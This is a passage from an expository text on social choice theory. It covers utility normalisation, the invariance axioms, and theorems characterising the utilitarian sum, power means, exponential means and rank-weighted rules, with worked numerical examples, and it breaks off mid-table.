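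Peitler and Schlag recommend normalising over the options on the menu for bargaining, since people would never agree to an option worse for them than having no deal. For policy they recommend normalising over all possible options, so that successive decisions are consistent. In one example, a monopolist with no production costs sells to students and adults, and a policymaker considers a ban on charging the two groups different prices. Without the ban, students pay $20 and adults $35, and the benefit to consumers beyond what they pay is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults. With the ban, everyone pays $30, and the benefits are $2,500 and $80,000. The total benefit in dollars is higher with the ban, at $82,500 compared with $71,250.

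Relative utilitarianism divides each group's benefit by what it would get if the good were free. Without the ban, both groups score 0.25. With it, students fall to about 0.06 and adults rise to about 0.33. The ban is an improvement only if students make up less than about 29 per cent of consumers, so it makes things worse if the groups are of equal size. A price of zero is a natural end point in this example, but in many areas of policy no option sets an obvious limit on how good or bad things could be. The result then depends on which possibilities the analyst includes.

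### An equal say

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons computer scientists give for normalising when they study voting and the division of goods. One is that it makes the sum independent of each person's unit. Another is that it is fair, because if everyone has the same amount of utility to spread over the options, everyone has something like one vote. Normalising also prevents a crude kind of manipulation. If a rule adds up raw reports, a person who reports enormous utilities for every item gets every item. Aziz also mentions a technical reason, which he calls somewhat "self-serving". If utilities have no bounds, researchers can hardly prove that a procedure comes close to the highest possible welfare.

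Aziz adds a justification that does not compare people. Suppose that an option has normalised utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). Its total is 1.9, which is 86 per cent of the best available total of 2.2. No available option can then give everyone at least 16 per cent more, because its total would exceed 2.2. This remains true if we multiply any person's utilities by a positive constant, since percentage gains stay the same. It can fail if we add a constant, so the guarantee still depends on where each person's zero is.

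Normalisation gives only limited protection against exaggeration, because people can still misreport how they rate the options between their best and their worst. In the example with x, y and z, y wins by 2.2 to 2 if everyone is honest. If person 1, who prefers x, rates y at 0 instead of 0.6, y's total falls to 1.6 and x wins. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and avoids a dictator is immune to lying.

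### A mild taste and a desperate need

The main objection to equal ranges is that they can give a mild taste as much weight as a desperate need. Suppose we can compare people after all, on a scale from the worst possible life to the best. One option feeds a hungry person, whose utility rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The other plays two comfortable people the music they like, raising each from 0.80 to 0.82. The total is 2.1 with the food and 1.74 with the music. But if we normalise over these two options, the music scores 2 and the food scores 1.

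Normalising over a wider set of options helps, as it did with the toys. If the set includes options in which the music lovers go hungry, the choice of music takes up only a small part of their range. But the objection returns if people's ranges really differ. Suppose that one person's possible lives run from 0.1 to 0.5, perhaps because of a severe illness, and another's run from 0.1 to 0.9. Normalising gives a gain to the first person twice the weight of an equal gain to the second. Some people would welcome extra weight for someone with poor prospects, but the rule gives the same extra weight to someone whose possible lives run from 0.5 to 0.9.

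Whether this is an error depends on what normalising is meant to achieve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims. Someone could hold that everyone's best options really are equally good and everyone's worst options equally bad, which is hard to believe of the hungry person and the music lovers. Someone could accept that ranges differ but equalise them for fairness, so that a person with extremely strong preferences does not dominate everyone else. This is coherent, but its defenders must admit that society will sometimes choose the option with less welfare. Or someone could deny that there are any facts about how people's utilities compare, and use the rule only to reach an equitable agreement. Karni and Weymark come closest to the fairness claim, since they grant that people may differ in their capacity for well-being but hold that such differences have no ethical significance.

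### Equal totals and equal variances

Normalisation can equalise something other than the range. Much of the work Aziz reviews sets the sum of each person's utilities over all items to 1, and Sen described a version of this in 1970, with the worst option at 0. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equalising the variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. The table applies the three methods to x, y and z. For equal variance, it scales each person's utilities to a variance of 1 and shifts them so that the worst option is at 0. The shift does not affect the ranking.

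| Method | Persons 1 and 2, each | Person 3 | Total for x | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | (1, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.2 |
| Equal total | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Equal variance | (2.43, 1.46, 0) | (0, 2.12, 0) | 4.87 | 5.04 |

All three methods rank x above y when z is absent and y above x when z is present, so switching between them does not prevent the reversal. They differ in how much influence they give person 3, whose preference for y over x counts 2.5 times as much as person 1's opposite preference under equal range, 4 times under equal total and 2.2 times under equal variance.

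Scaling everyone's utilities to the same total favours people who want only one thing. Someone with utilities in the proportions (0, 0, 1) gets a gap of 1 between worst and best, whereas someone with (0, 1, 1), who would be happy with anything but the first option, gets a gap of only 0.5. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that these preferences are mirror images and should have equal influence, as they do when ranges or variances are equalised.

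One objection to equal ranges is that they give too much weight to people who rate every option as either acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose there are 100 options. Person P places half of them at 1, including b, and half at 0, including c. Person Q places one option at 1, one at 0, b at 0.4, c at 0.6 and the other 96 at 0.5. Under equal ranges, P's preference for b counts five times as much as Q's preference for c, although a gap of 0.2 is large by Q's standards. If both scales are instead normalised to a variance of 1, P's preference has a strength of 2 and Q's a strength of 2.77, so c wins.

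Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue that, because a person with the same utility for every option has no influence, we can measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from being all equal. With ordinary geometric distance, equal say implies equal variance. If only the largest deviation counts, it implies equal ranges, and if we add up the absolute deviations, it implies an equal average distance from the median. They think ordinary distance is the most natural choice, but concede that it is not obviously right. A separate argument from voting power also supports equal variance. It starts from the requirement that a small increase in anyone's influence should bring the same expected benefit, as that person measures benefit.

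Equal variance, unlike equal range, has the weakness of depending on how we count options. If we list y twice, perhaps because it comes in two colours that nobody cares about, x wins by 5.60 to 5.36. Under equal ranges the totals are still 2 and 2.2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise that their method needs a weight for each option, and propose using the probability the decision-maker gave it before learning anything about the world. A planner who normalises people's utilities this way would therefore need to choose one set of these probabilities for everyone.

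### Scores on a shared scale

Normalised utilities are easy to confuse with scores on a public scale from 0 to 1. On a public scale, 0 and 1 mean the same thing for everyone, for instance the worst and the best possible life, and nobody has to use the whole range. The music lovers would score their two options at 0.80 and 0.82. Normalising over these options changes the scores to 0 and 1, so a normalised 0 can stand for a very good life.

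If A and B are the only options, the utilitarian sum on a public scale ranks A above B by 1.5 to 1.4. Normalising gives the first person 0 in A and 1 in B, and the other two people the reverse, so A wins by 2 to 1 regardless of the sizes of their gains and losses. If the first person's utility in B were 0.9 instead of 0.4, B would win on the public scale by 1.9 to 1.5, but A would still win by 2 to 1 after normalising. Adding another option could change the normalised ranking of A and B, but not their public scores.

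Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, suggests a way to move from individually normalised scales to a shared one. Among rules that add up utilities, Marchant singles out relative utilitarianism with one extra axiom. If one option is best for one person and worst for another, and a second option is the reverse, the rule must choose both options or neither. A planner who rejects this axiom could restate it using two reference options that mean the same to everyone, instead of each person's own best and worst. These options would fix a shared scale, provided that everyone understands them in the same way. Even with a public scale, people may still normalise. In range voting, where voters score each candidate from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins, voters who give their favourite 1 and their least favourite 0 have normalised their own scores.

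## Which rules satisfy one axiom, and which satisfy both

Once people's utilities are on a shared scale, one can add them, multiply them, look only at the lowest, or use a more complex rule. Translation invariance and scale invariance narrow the choice of rule. The classic theorems on how much they narrow it do not bound utility, except that those about scale invariance often assume that utilities are positive.

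If the ranking must be separable, meaning that unaffected people do not influence it, scale invariance allows one family of rules, translation invariance allows another, and only the utilitarian sum belongs to both. Without separability, many rules satisfy both axioms, including the minimum and rank-weighted sums.

### Why separable rules add something up

If a ranking for three or more people satisfies separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, it must add up the same continuous, increasing function f of each person's utility. Blackorby and colleagues show this using theorems by the economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman. For the product rule, f is the logarithm.

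The proof needs a third person, Carl, to compare changes in Ann's utility. Suppose that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 for Ann exactly makes up for a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 for Carl, and that a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 for Ann makes up for the same fall. Ann's two gains are then worth the same, and by separability this holds whatever Ben's utility is. Suppose also that a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 for Ben makes up for a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 for Ann. Ben's gain is then worth as much as either of Ann's.

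We can therefore count each of these steps as 1, whoever takes it, divide the steps into smaller ones of equal value, and let f be the number of steps a person has climbed. The better outcome is the one with more steps in total. With only two people, there is no third person whose welfare can serve as the measuring rod.

The slope of f at a person's utility is that person's weight, which is how much a small gain to them counts. The ratio of two people's weights is the rate at which society will trade a small loss to one for a small gain to the other. Each invariance axiom restricts how this ratio can vary.

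### Scale invariance leaves the power means

Suppose a person at 0.2 has twice the weight of a person at 0.4, so that a gain of 0.001 to the worse-off person makes up for a loss of 0.002 to the better-off one. If we halve all utilities, scale invariance requires that a gain of 0.0005 to someone at 0.1 make up for a loss of 0.001 to someone at 0.2, so the ratio of weights is again two. In general, the ratio of two people's weights can depend only on the ratio of their utilities.

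In this example, every doubling of utility halves the weight, so quadrupling utility cuts the weight to a quarter. A weight that follows such a pattern at every level must be a power of utility, u^(δ−1) for some number δ. These are the weights of the Atkinson rules, whose equal equivalents are the power means. A power mean is found by raising each utility to the power δ, taking the average, and raising the result to the power 1/δ. When δ is 0, the equal equivalent is the geometric mean, which gives the product rule.

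When δ is 1, the weight is constant and the rule is the utilitarian sum. Lower values of δ favour the worse off more strongly, and as δ falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest utility. Between A = (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and B = (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the preferred outcome switches from A to B when δ drops below about 0.34. Values above 1 favour the better off, which the Pigou-Dalton principle excludes. The version in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) has no anonymity condition, so each person can also have their own fixed weight.

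*Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions* (Blackorby and Donaldson 1982) shows how the result changes when utilities can be negative. Logarithms and negative powers are ruled out because they go to minus infinity at 0. The remaining functions are u^r for people at or above 0 and −β(−u)^r for people below it, with r and β positive. Zero must then represent a meaningful level of utility, such as a poverty line.

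Few of these rules favour the worse off across the whole scale. With r at 1/2, raising someone from −1 to −0.81 adds 0.10β to the total, whereas raising someone from −0.25 to −0.06 adds 0.26β, so the same gain counts for less when the recipient is worse off. With r above 1, the same problem arises among people above 0. Blackorby and colleagues note that only r = 1 with β at or above 1 avoids it. A prioritarian who wants scale invariance on both sides of 0 can therefore at most give people below 0 a higher constant weight than people above it.

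### Translation invariance leaves the exponential means

Under translation invariance, the ratio of two people's weights can depend only on the difference between their utilities. If an extra 0.1 of utility halves a person's weight, an extra 0.2 cuts it to a quarter. So the weight of a person with utility u must be proportional to e^(−gu) for some number g. The rule adds up −e^(−gu) over all people, or u if g is 0. This is the Kolm–Pollak rule, with g equal to 1/λ. Its equal equivalent is an exponential mean, −(1/g) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−gu).

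The larger g is, the more the rule favours the worse off, and as g grows without limit, its ranking approaches the ranking by minimum utility. If g is negative, the rule adds up e^(−gu) without the minus sign in front and favours the better off. Blackorby and Bossert list only the rules with g ≥ 0, but their conditions also allow negative values, which d'Aspremont includes.

Except when g is 0, these rules violate scale invariance. Here is the rule with g = 5 applied to A and B:

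| | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | −0.448 | −0.320 | B |
| All utilities multiplied by 0.1 | −2.350 | −2.378 | A |

At the original utilities, a small gain to the first person in A, at 0.2, counts about 12 times as much as the same gain to the third, at 0.7. After the change, these two people are at 0.02 and 0.07, and the gain to the first counts only 1.28 times as much. The rule now behaves almost like the sum, which ranks A higher. The ranking switches from B to A when the multiplier falls below about a third. An analyst who only switches to a unit ten times as large must also convert g, to 50, and B then stays ahead.

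### Only the sum satisfies both

The sum belongs to both families, since it has δ = 1 and g = 0. The effect of halving a gap has already ruled out every prioritarian alternative, and a comparison of weights rules out all other separable rules too. Suppose that the ratio of two people's weights depends only on the ratio of their utilities and also only on the difference. The following ratios must then be equal:

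- weight at 0.2 to weight at 0.4
- weight at 0.4 to weight at 0.8, because the utilities are again in the ratio 1 to 2
- weight at 0.2 to weight at 0.6, because the difference is again 0.4

The top and bottom lines together imply that the weights at 0.4 and 0.6 are equal. By translation invariance, any two people whose welfare differs by 0.2 then have equal weights, and starting from other numbers gives the same result for any other gap. So everybody has the same weight, and the rule is the utilitarian sum.

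These arguments assume that f has a slope everywhere. The full proofs need only continuity and rely on the theory of functional equations. Eric Maskin published the result about the sum in 1978. Blackorby and Bossert state it for three or more people, with anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability and invariance to common shifts and scalings. D'Aspremont's statement omits separability, which the theorem needs because the rank-weighted sum satisfies all the other conditions.

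### Without continuity

Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in 1978 that, without assuming continuity, only two kinds of ranking for three or more people satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, both invariance axioms and a weak condition called minimal equity. One is leximin. The other ranks outcomes by the utilitarian sum whenever totals differ but may break ties, for example by leximin. With that tie-break, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is better than A, although both total 1.5. Minimal equity requires that in at least one case where two people's interests conflict, society does not prefer the more unequal outcome. Its only effect here is to exclude leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which gives priority to the best off.

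So in Maskin's theorem, continuity rules out leximin. Blackorby and Bossert describe continuity as a regularity condition, but someone who believes in absolute priority for the worst off has a good reason to reject it and can accept every other condition in the theorem.

The sum and leximin both satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. If we add invariance to individual shifts and a common change of unit, only the sum remains. If we instead add invariance to applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utility, so that only levels of utility are comparable, only leximin remains. D'Aspremont calls it "disturbing" that invariance axioms can account for the whole difference between the two rules. This is odd if the axioms only describe what we can measure, because utilitarians and defenders of the worst off disagree about what people owe one another. D'Aspremont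 responds by allowing richer comparisons, which brings in invariance to common shifts and common scalings.

### Without separability

If unaffected people may influence the ranking, both axioms together still impose a definite form. Let m be the mean of a utility vector u, and let d be the list of everyone's deviations from it. For A, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations are (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). By translation invariance, the equal equivalent of u is m plus the equal equivalent of d. By scale invariance, doubling all deviations doubles the equal equivalent of d. So the rule must have the form

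W(u) = m + h(d), where h(kd) = k h(d) for every k > 0.

Kevin Roberts proved a version of this in 1980 without assuming continuity. Any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and the two axioms has such a formula, and it always ranks an outcome with a higher value as better. The rule may rank outcomes with equal values in any way that respects the axioms, so leximin qualifies, with the minimum as its formula.

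| Rule | What it adds to the mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Nothing | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Minimum | The lowest deviation | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Half mean, half minimum | Half the lowest deviation | 0.350 | 0.433 |
| Rank-weighted sum | The deviations, weighted 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 from the lowest up | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | Minus half the standard deviation | 0.392 | 0.420 |
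| Median | The middle deviation | 0.600 | 0.400 |

Some choices of h give a rule that satisfies both axioms but violates weak Pareto. One example is the mean minus the standard deviation, which assigns 0 to (0, 0, 0) and −0.044 to (0.01, 0.01, 0.4), although everyone is better off in the second society.

Roberts's own example is a mixture of the mean and the minimum. An observer can vary the priority for the worst off continuously by changing the weight on the minimum, and B ranks above A when that weight is more than a seventh. Blackorby and colleagues describe another family with one parameter, δ, which is unrelated to the Atkinson parameter. The i-th person from the top gets the weight i^δ − (i−1)^δ. The rule is the sum at δ = 1 and approaches the minimum as δ grows. At δ = 2 the weights on three people, from best off to worst off, are 1, 3 and 5, which gives the welfare rule behind the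 Gini index of inequality. The ranking of A and B switches at about δ = 1.48.

The table includes the median to show that the two axioms do not by themselves favour equality. The median also uses only comparisons of welfare levels. Blackorby and Bossert report that if the ranking must stay the same whenever everyone's welfare undergoes the same increasing transformation, then continuity, weak Pareto and anonymity leave only rules that depend on the welfare level at a single rank, such as the lowest (the minimum) or the middle (the median).

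### Two people and a kink at equality

With two people, the class is simple enough to draw. Ann's utility is on the horizontal axis and Ben's is on the vertical axis. The points where they are equally well off form a diagonal line. An indifference line joins all the points that are equally good.

Suppose that (0.3, 0.6) is as good as (0.4, 0.4). As in Roberts's example, the two axioms together preserve this tie when both people's distances from 0.4 are multiplied by the same positive number, so (0.2, 0.8) is also as good as (0.4, 0.4). The indifference line therefore runs straight from (0.4, 0.4) through (0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). Anonymity gives a mirror image through (0.6, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2), and the two lines form a corner at (0.4, 0.4). Shifting both people's welfare by the same amount moves this shape along the diagonal, so one tie between an equal and an unequal outcome determines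 the ranking of every pair of outcomes.

The table gives the utility Ben needs if the outcome is to be exactly as good as (0.4, 0.4).

| Ann's utility | Sum | Weight of 2/3 on the worse off | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Impossible | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Impossible | 0.533 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 or more | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

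For the sum, the two pieces of the indifference curve form a straight line. For the minimum, they form a right angle. Weights on the worse off between 1/2 and 1 give corners in between, and weights below 1/2 bend the curve the other way, in favour of the better off. d'Aspremont and Gevers give the general theorem for two people without assuming anonymity, so the two pieces can have unrelated slopes.

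The product rule's indifference curve is smooth, so starting from equality, a nearly equal gain to one person offsets a small loss to the other. Under the two axioms, any concern for inequality puts a corner in the curve at equality, so the gain must exceed the loss by a fixed proportion, however small the loss. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 0.4 and Ann falls to 0.39. Ben must rise to 0.4103 to keep the product unchanged. With a weight of 2/3 on the worse off, he must rise to 0.42, a gain twice as large as Ann's loss.

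### Sets of weights

With three or more people, the two axioms allow many more shapes than a single corner. Adding convexity narrows the possibilities. It requires that if u is at least as good as v, then any average of the two vectors is also at least as good as v, which expresses a preference for evening out welfare. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, who adapt a theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, every ranking that satisfies convexity, continuity, weak Pareto and both invariance axioms has a set of possible weights for the people in society. It evaluates an outcome by the lowest weighted average that any weights in the set produce.

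For three people, each choice of weights corresponds to a point in a triangle. At a corner, one person has all the weight, and at the centre all three have equal weight.

- If the set contains only the centre, the rule is the utilitarian sum.
- If it is the whole triangle, the rule is the minimum, since putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the lowest average.
- The rank-weighted sum with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has a hexagon, whose six corners are the six ways of distributing these weights among three people.
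- A half-and-half mixture of the mean and the minimum has a smaller triangle.
- The mean minus half the standard deviation has a disc around the centre.

With anonymity, the set must be symmetric, so that no one is favoured by name. The median is absent because it violates convexity.

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes the same idea as a game. A Dæmon designs a society, and an Angel who wants to punish the Dæmon then chooses which member the Dæmon will become. If the Angel can pick anyone, the Dæmon does best to maximise the worst-off person's utility, as in John Rawls's argument that we should choose social arrangements without knowing our own place in them. If the Angel can only choose among certain lotteries over people, the Dæmon maximises the lowest weighted average utility. The smaller the set of lotteries,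 the closer the Dæmon's choice comes to a utilitarian's.

The picture makes the rules easier to compare, but it doesn't show which set to choose from what d'Aspremont and Gevers call "an embarrassment of riches".

### Separability among people who keep their places

Udo Ebert found in 1988 that only rank-weighted sums with positive weights satisfy the weaker form of separability together with both invariance axioms, anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity. This form of separability covers only unaffected people who keep their place in the order. An unaffected person may move from 0.6 to 1 while remaining at the top, but may not drop from the top to the bottom. As in Sakamoto's family of rules, the two invariance axioms make the function for each rank a straight line.

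The condition excludes the mean minus half the standard deviation. Suppose that two people have either (0.4, 0.4) or (0.3, 0.54), and that a third is better off than both. If the third person is at 0.6, the distribution with the equal pair scores higher, by 0.420 to 0.415. If the third person is at 1, the distribution with the unequal pair scores higher, by 0.468 to 0.459. A rank-weighted sum would rank the two pairs the same way in both cases, because the third person is best off in both.

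D'Aspremont and Gevers derive the same rules from a different invariance condition. They let the constants differ between people, provided that the constant never falls from a worse-off person to a better-off one, and also allow a common change of unit. For example, adding 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to the worst-off, middle and best-off person turns A into (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) and B into (0.4, 0.5, 0.8). B's rank-weighted sum is still 0.017 higher than A's, because nobody's rank has changed. Rank-weighted sums, some of whose weights may be zero, are the only rules that satisfy invariance to all such changes together with continuity, weak Pareto and anonymity.

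Some rules combine Ebert's condition with just one of the invariance axioms. They apply rank weights to a power, the logarithm or an exponential function of utility, so they favour people both for ranking low and for being badly off in absolute terms. Cousins proposes one such family, the Gini power means, for machine learning.

### Individual shifts and individual units

If people's utility levels are not comparable, so that a ranking must be invariant to individual shifts, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto and anonymity. This holds for two people as well as for more. John Milnor's short proof sorts and shifts two vectors with the same total until both consist of zeros. The result does not assume continuity or separability. Separability follows from the invariance condition, because an individual shift can move an unaffected person's utility from any value to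 any other without changing anyone else's.

D'Aspremont and Gevers show that without anonymity, but with continuity, the rule is a weighted sum in which some people may have zero weight. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* proves that the classical result still holds when the planner considers only combinations of utility functions that are comparable with one another. This restriction leaves fewer cases for the axioms to apply to, so the result was not obvious.

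Suppose next that units differ between people as well. Under equal weights, A ranks above B by 1.5 to 1.4. If we record the first person's utility in a unit a tenth as large, the first person has 2 in A and 4 in B, and B ranks above A by 5 to 3.3. Every weighted sum has this problem for some pair of outcomes unless it gives all the weight to one person, because magnifying one person's gains enough makes them outweigh another's losses. Blackorby and Bossert state that, given continuity and weak Pareto, only dictatorships are invariant to individual shifts and changes of unit. If strong Pareto replaces continuity and weak Pareto, the result is a hierarchy, in which society follows the person at the top and, when that person is indifferent, the next one down. This rules out anonymity.

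A common zero helps only if it has a fixed meaning. D'Aspremont proves that if everyone shares an arbitrary origin but units still differ, the rule is again a dictatorship. But if 0 is fixed and utilities are positive, people's units can differ without one person deciding everything. Taking logarithms turns a change in a person's unit into a shift in that person's log utility, so the rule must be a weighted sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way as a weighted product. This is why the traffic planners who could not compare commuters' delays multiplied their savings. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* shows that the result depends on which signs utilities can take. If utilities can also be negative, continuity and weak Pareto again produce a dictator. If they can be positive or 0, a weighted product is still possible, but no continuous ranking satisfies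 strong Pareto.

### Homogeneity without translation invariance in machine learning

Traffic planners adopt scale invariance alone if they measure everyone's savings in a common unit, such as money, but treat 0 as fixed. Shilov and colleagues show that this restricts them to Atkinson rules for savings.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) also assumes homogeneity, under the name multiplicative linearity. A face recognition system, for example, may make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. The paper combines the groups' average losses into one number for the harm to all groups, called malfare. Homogeneity, an axiom that fixes the unit, and conditions that go back to Debreu and Gorman together allow only weighted power means. The power is at most 1 for welfare and at least 1 for malfare, so in both cases the worse-off groups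 count for more.

Cousins's main reason for homogeneity is that it keeps malfare in the same unit as the losses. The aim is to guarantee that a system trained on a limited sample will, with high probability, come within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible malfare, whichever malfare function the designer picks. Suppose every group's loss is 0.1 under one model and 0.5 under another. If malfare is the average of the tenth powers, the two models differ by less than 0.001, so a guarantee with a tolerance of 0.001 allows either one. Their power means are 0.1 and 0.5. Both measures rank the models the same way, so homogeneity affects only the size of the malfare values here.

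Power means for welfare can still be hard to estimate. If two groups have utilities of 0.01 and 1, their geometric mean is 0.1, but it drops to 0 if the lower utility is really 0. An error of 0.01 in the data thus becomes an error of 0.1 in the result. Malfare functions don't magnify errors like this, which Cousins sees as a reason to measure harm directly. Turning losses into gains and maximising welfare is not generally equivalent to minimising malfare, except when one adds up the losses or looks only at the worst-off group.

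These two cases are also the only power means that satisfy translation invariance. With power 2, for example, adding the same amount to every loss can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that one model has losses of 0.1 and 0.4 for two groups and another has 0.28 for both. Their malfare is 0.292 and 0.28, so the second model is better. If blurrier images raise every loss by 0.3, the figures become 0.570 and 0.58, and the first model is better. The gap between the groups has not changed under either model. The argument about units gives no reason to think that this gap matters less when the system works badly for everyone, though a designer may still think so.

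## Whether the theorems hold inside a fixed interval

Most of the proofs behind these results shift and rescale utility vectors freely. When utilities must stay between 0 and 1, any shift would take (0, 0.5, 1) out of range, so translation invariance puts no direct limit on how a rule ranks this vector against others.

This allows strange rules. Suppose a rule ranks utility vectors by their mean, except that any vector with one person at 0 and another at 1 ranks below all the rest. The rule then places (0, 0, 0) above (0, 0.5, 1), yet it satisfies translation invariance and anonymity. It also satisfies weak Pareto, which never applies to the exceptional vectors because nobody can be worse off than a person at 0 or better off than a person at 1.

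On an unbounded scale this combination is impossible. There, weak Pareto makes (0, 0.5, 1) better than (−0.1, 0.4, 0.8). The second vector is (0, 0.5, 0.9) shifted down by 0.1, so it is as good as 0.367 for everyone, and hence better than (0, 0, 0). Inside the interval, we need another condition to exclude the rule. Strong Pareto, continuity or scale invariance would each be enough. For example, the rule violates scale invariance because it ranks (0, 0.5, 1) below (0, 0, 0) but ranks the halved vector, (0, 0.25, 0.5), above (0, 0, 0).

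The step from ranking outcomes to ranking utility vectors still works inside a fixed interval. The proof by d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, only moves existing utility vectors from one outcome to another, so it uses no number outside the interval. Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, gives a similar argument that works for any set of possible scores.

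### Shrinking first makes room

If a rule satisfies scale invariance as well as translation invariance, we can halve (0, 0.5, 1) to get (0, 0.25, 0.5), which we can then shift up by as much as 0.5. In fact, any list x of real numbers fits into the interval once we multiply it by a small enough k > 0 and add a suitable c. The equal equivalent W of a rule on the interval therefore gives a value to every such list:

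W(x) = (W(kx + c) − c) / k.

Dividing (−1, 2, 5) by 6 and adding 1/6 gives (0, 1/2, 1). Under the rank-weighted sum with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from worst off to best off, the equal equivalent of (0, 1/2, 1) is 1/3, and undoing the two changes gives (1/3 − 1/6) × 6 = 1. If we instead divide by 10 and add 0.2, we get (0.1, 0.4, 0.7), whose equal equivalent is 0.3, and undoing the changes again gives (0.3 − 0.2) × 10 = 1.

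The choice of k and c never matters. Suppose that kx + c and k′x + c′ both lie in the interval and that k′ is no larger than k. Let r = k′/k. Multiplying kx + c by r gives k′x + rc, which stays in the interval because r is at most 1. Adding c′ − rc then gives k′x + c′. One shrinking and one shift therefore lead from the first vector to the second without leaving the interval, and the two axioms imply

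W(k′x + c′) = rW(kx + c) + c′ − rc.

Subtracting c′ and dividing by k′ turns the right-hand side into (W(kx + c) − c)/k, the value that k and c gave.

The extended W satisfies both axioms for all real utilities. It is the only extension that does, because any such extension must satisfy W(kx + c) = kW(x) + c, which is the definition rearranged. Rules without an equal equivalent, such as leximin, extend similarly. To rank x against y, we map both into the interval with the same k and c and rank the results.

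If a rule meets any of the other conditions on the interval, its extension meets that condition everywhere. Transitivity involves three utility vectors and separability four, and a single choice of k and c brings them all into the interval. For continuity, we choose k and c so that the vectors end up strictly between 0 and 1, which leaves room for small changes.

The theorems therefore hold inside the interval for rules that satisfy both axioms. If a rule other than the sum met the conditions of Maskin's theorem in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* on the interval, it would extend to a rule other than the sum that met them on the whole line, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to Roberts's formula, Ebert's theorem about rank-weighted sums, and Deschamps and Gevers's theorem, which does not assume continuity.

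The extension also gives a value to the deviations from the mean in Roberts's formula, which can fall outside the interval. A's deviations, (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), are not a utility vector on the interval because one entry is negative. Adding 0.5 to each entry gives A, whose equal equivalent under the rank-weighted sum is 0.417, so the deviations have a value of 0.417 − 0.5 = −0.083.

### One axiom at a time

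Scale invariance alone extends a rule from the interval to all vectors of nonnegative utilities, but not to vectors with negative utilities, since we can shrink only the former until they fit. If 0 lay inside the interval and not at its edge, we could shrink any vector until it fit. Part of *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) covers this case, with vectors that contain a payoff for each possible state of the world instead of a utility for each person. Homogeneity applies there only if the scaled vector stays in the permitted set.

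Translation invariance alone gives a weaker result, because we can shift a vector into the interval only if the gap between the best off and the worst off is at most 1. Theorists of financial risk face a similar problem when a regulator has specified how risky some positions are and they want to know whether any general risk measure agrees. *Niveloids and their extensions* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an extension to exist. Niveloids are, roughly, functions W that never fall when an input rises and that satisfy W(u + c) = W(u) + c.

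A continuous rule on the interval that satisfies weak Pareto and translation invariance always has an extension. The key step is that if nobody is more than 0.3 better off in u than in v, then W(u) exceeds W(v) by at most 0.3. Lowering everyone in u by 0.3, but not below 0, gives a vector u′ in which nobody has more than in v. Adding 0.3 to everyone in u′ gives a vector that is still in the interval and in which everyone has at least as much as in u. So W(u) is at most W(u′) + 0.3, which is at most W(v) + 0.3. The same argument works for any other number between 0 and 1.

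We can then define W(x) for any x as the largest value of W(u) + s, where u is in the interval and everyone has at least s more in x than in u. The inequality ensures that this agrees with the original W inside the interval. The strange rule at the beginning has no such extension because it is not continuous.

However, the extension need not be unique. The mean is translation-invariant on the whole line, and so is the mean minus a tenth of any amount by which the gap between the best off and the worst off exceeds 1. The two rules agree on every vector with entries between 0 and 1, but for (0, 0, 2) the first gives 0.667 and the second gives 0.567. Observers who agree about every case on the bounded scale may therefore disagree once the scale widens.

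The ambiguity disappears if the rule is separable and we require its extension to be separable too. To derive the exponential means, we compare the weights of people whose utilities differ by less than 1, so the derivation works inside the interval and fixes the number g.

### Milnor's proof by subtraction

Invariance to individual shifts singles out the utilitarian sum without a scaling axiom, and Milnor's proof of this uses only utilities inside the interval. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted the proof to welfare from his work on decisions under uncertainty. They allow any bounded utility function but set no common bound, so their utilities can be arbitrarily large.

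The proof takes two vectors with the same total and repeats two operations. Sorting each vector from lowest to highest changes nothing of moral importance, by anonymity. Subtracting the smaller of the two entries in each position from both vectors is an individual shift, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Here are the operations applied to A and an equal society with the same mean:

| Operation | From A | From the equal society |
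|---|---|---|
| Start, already sorted | (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
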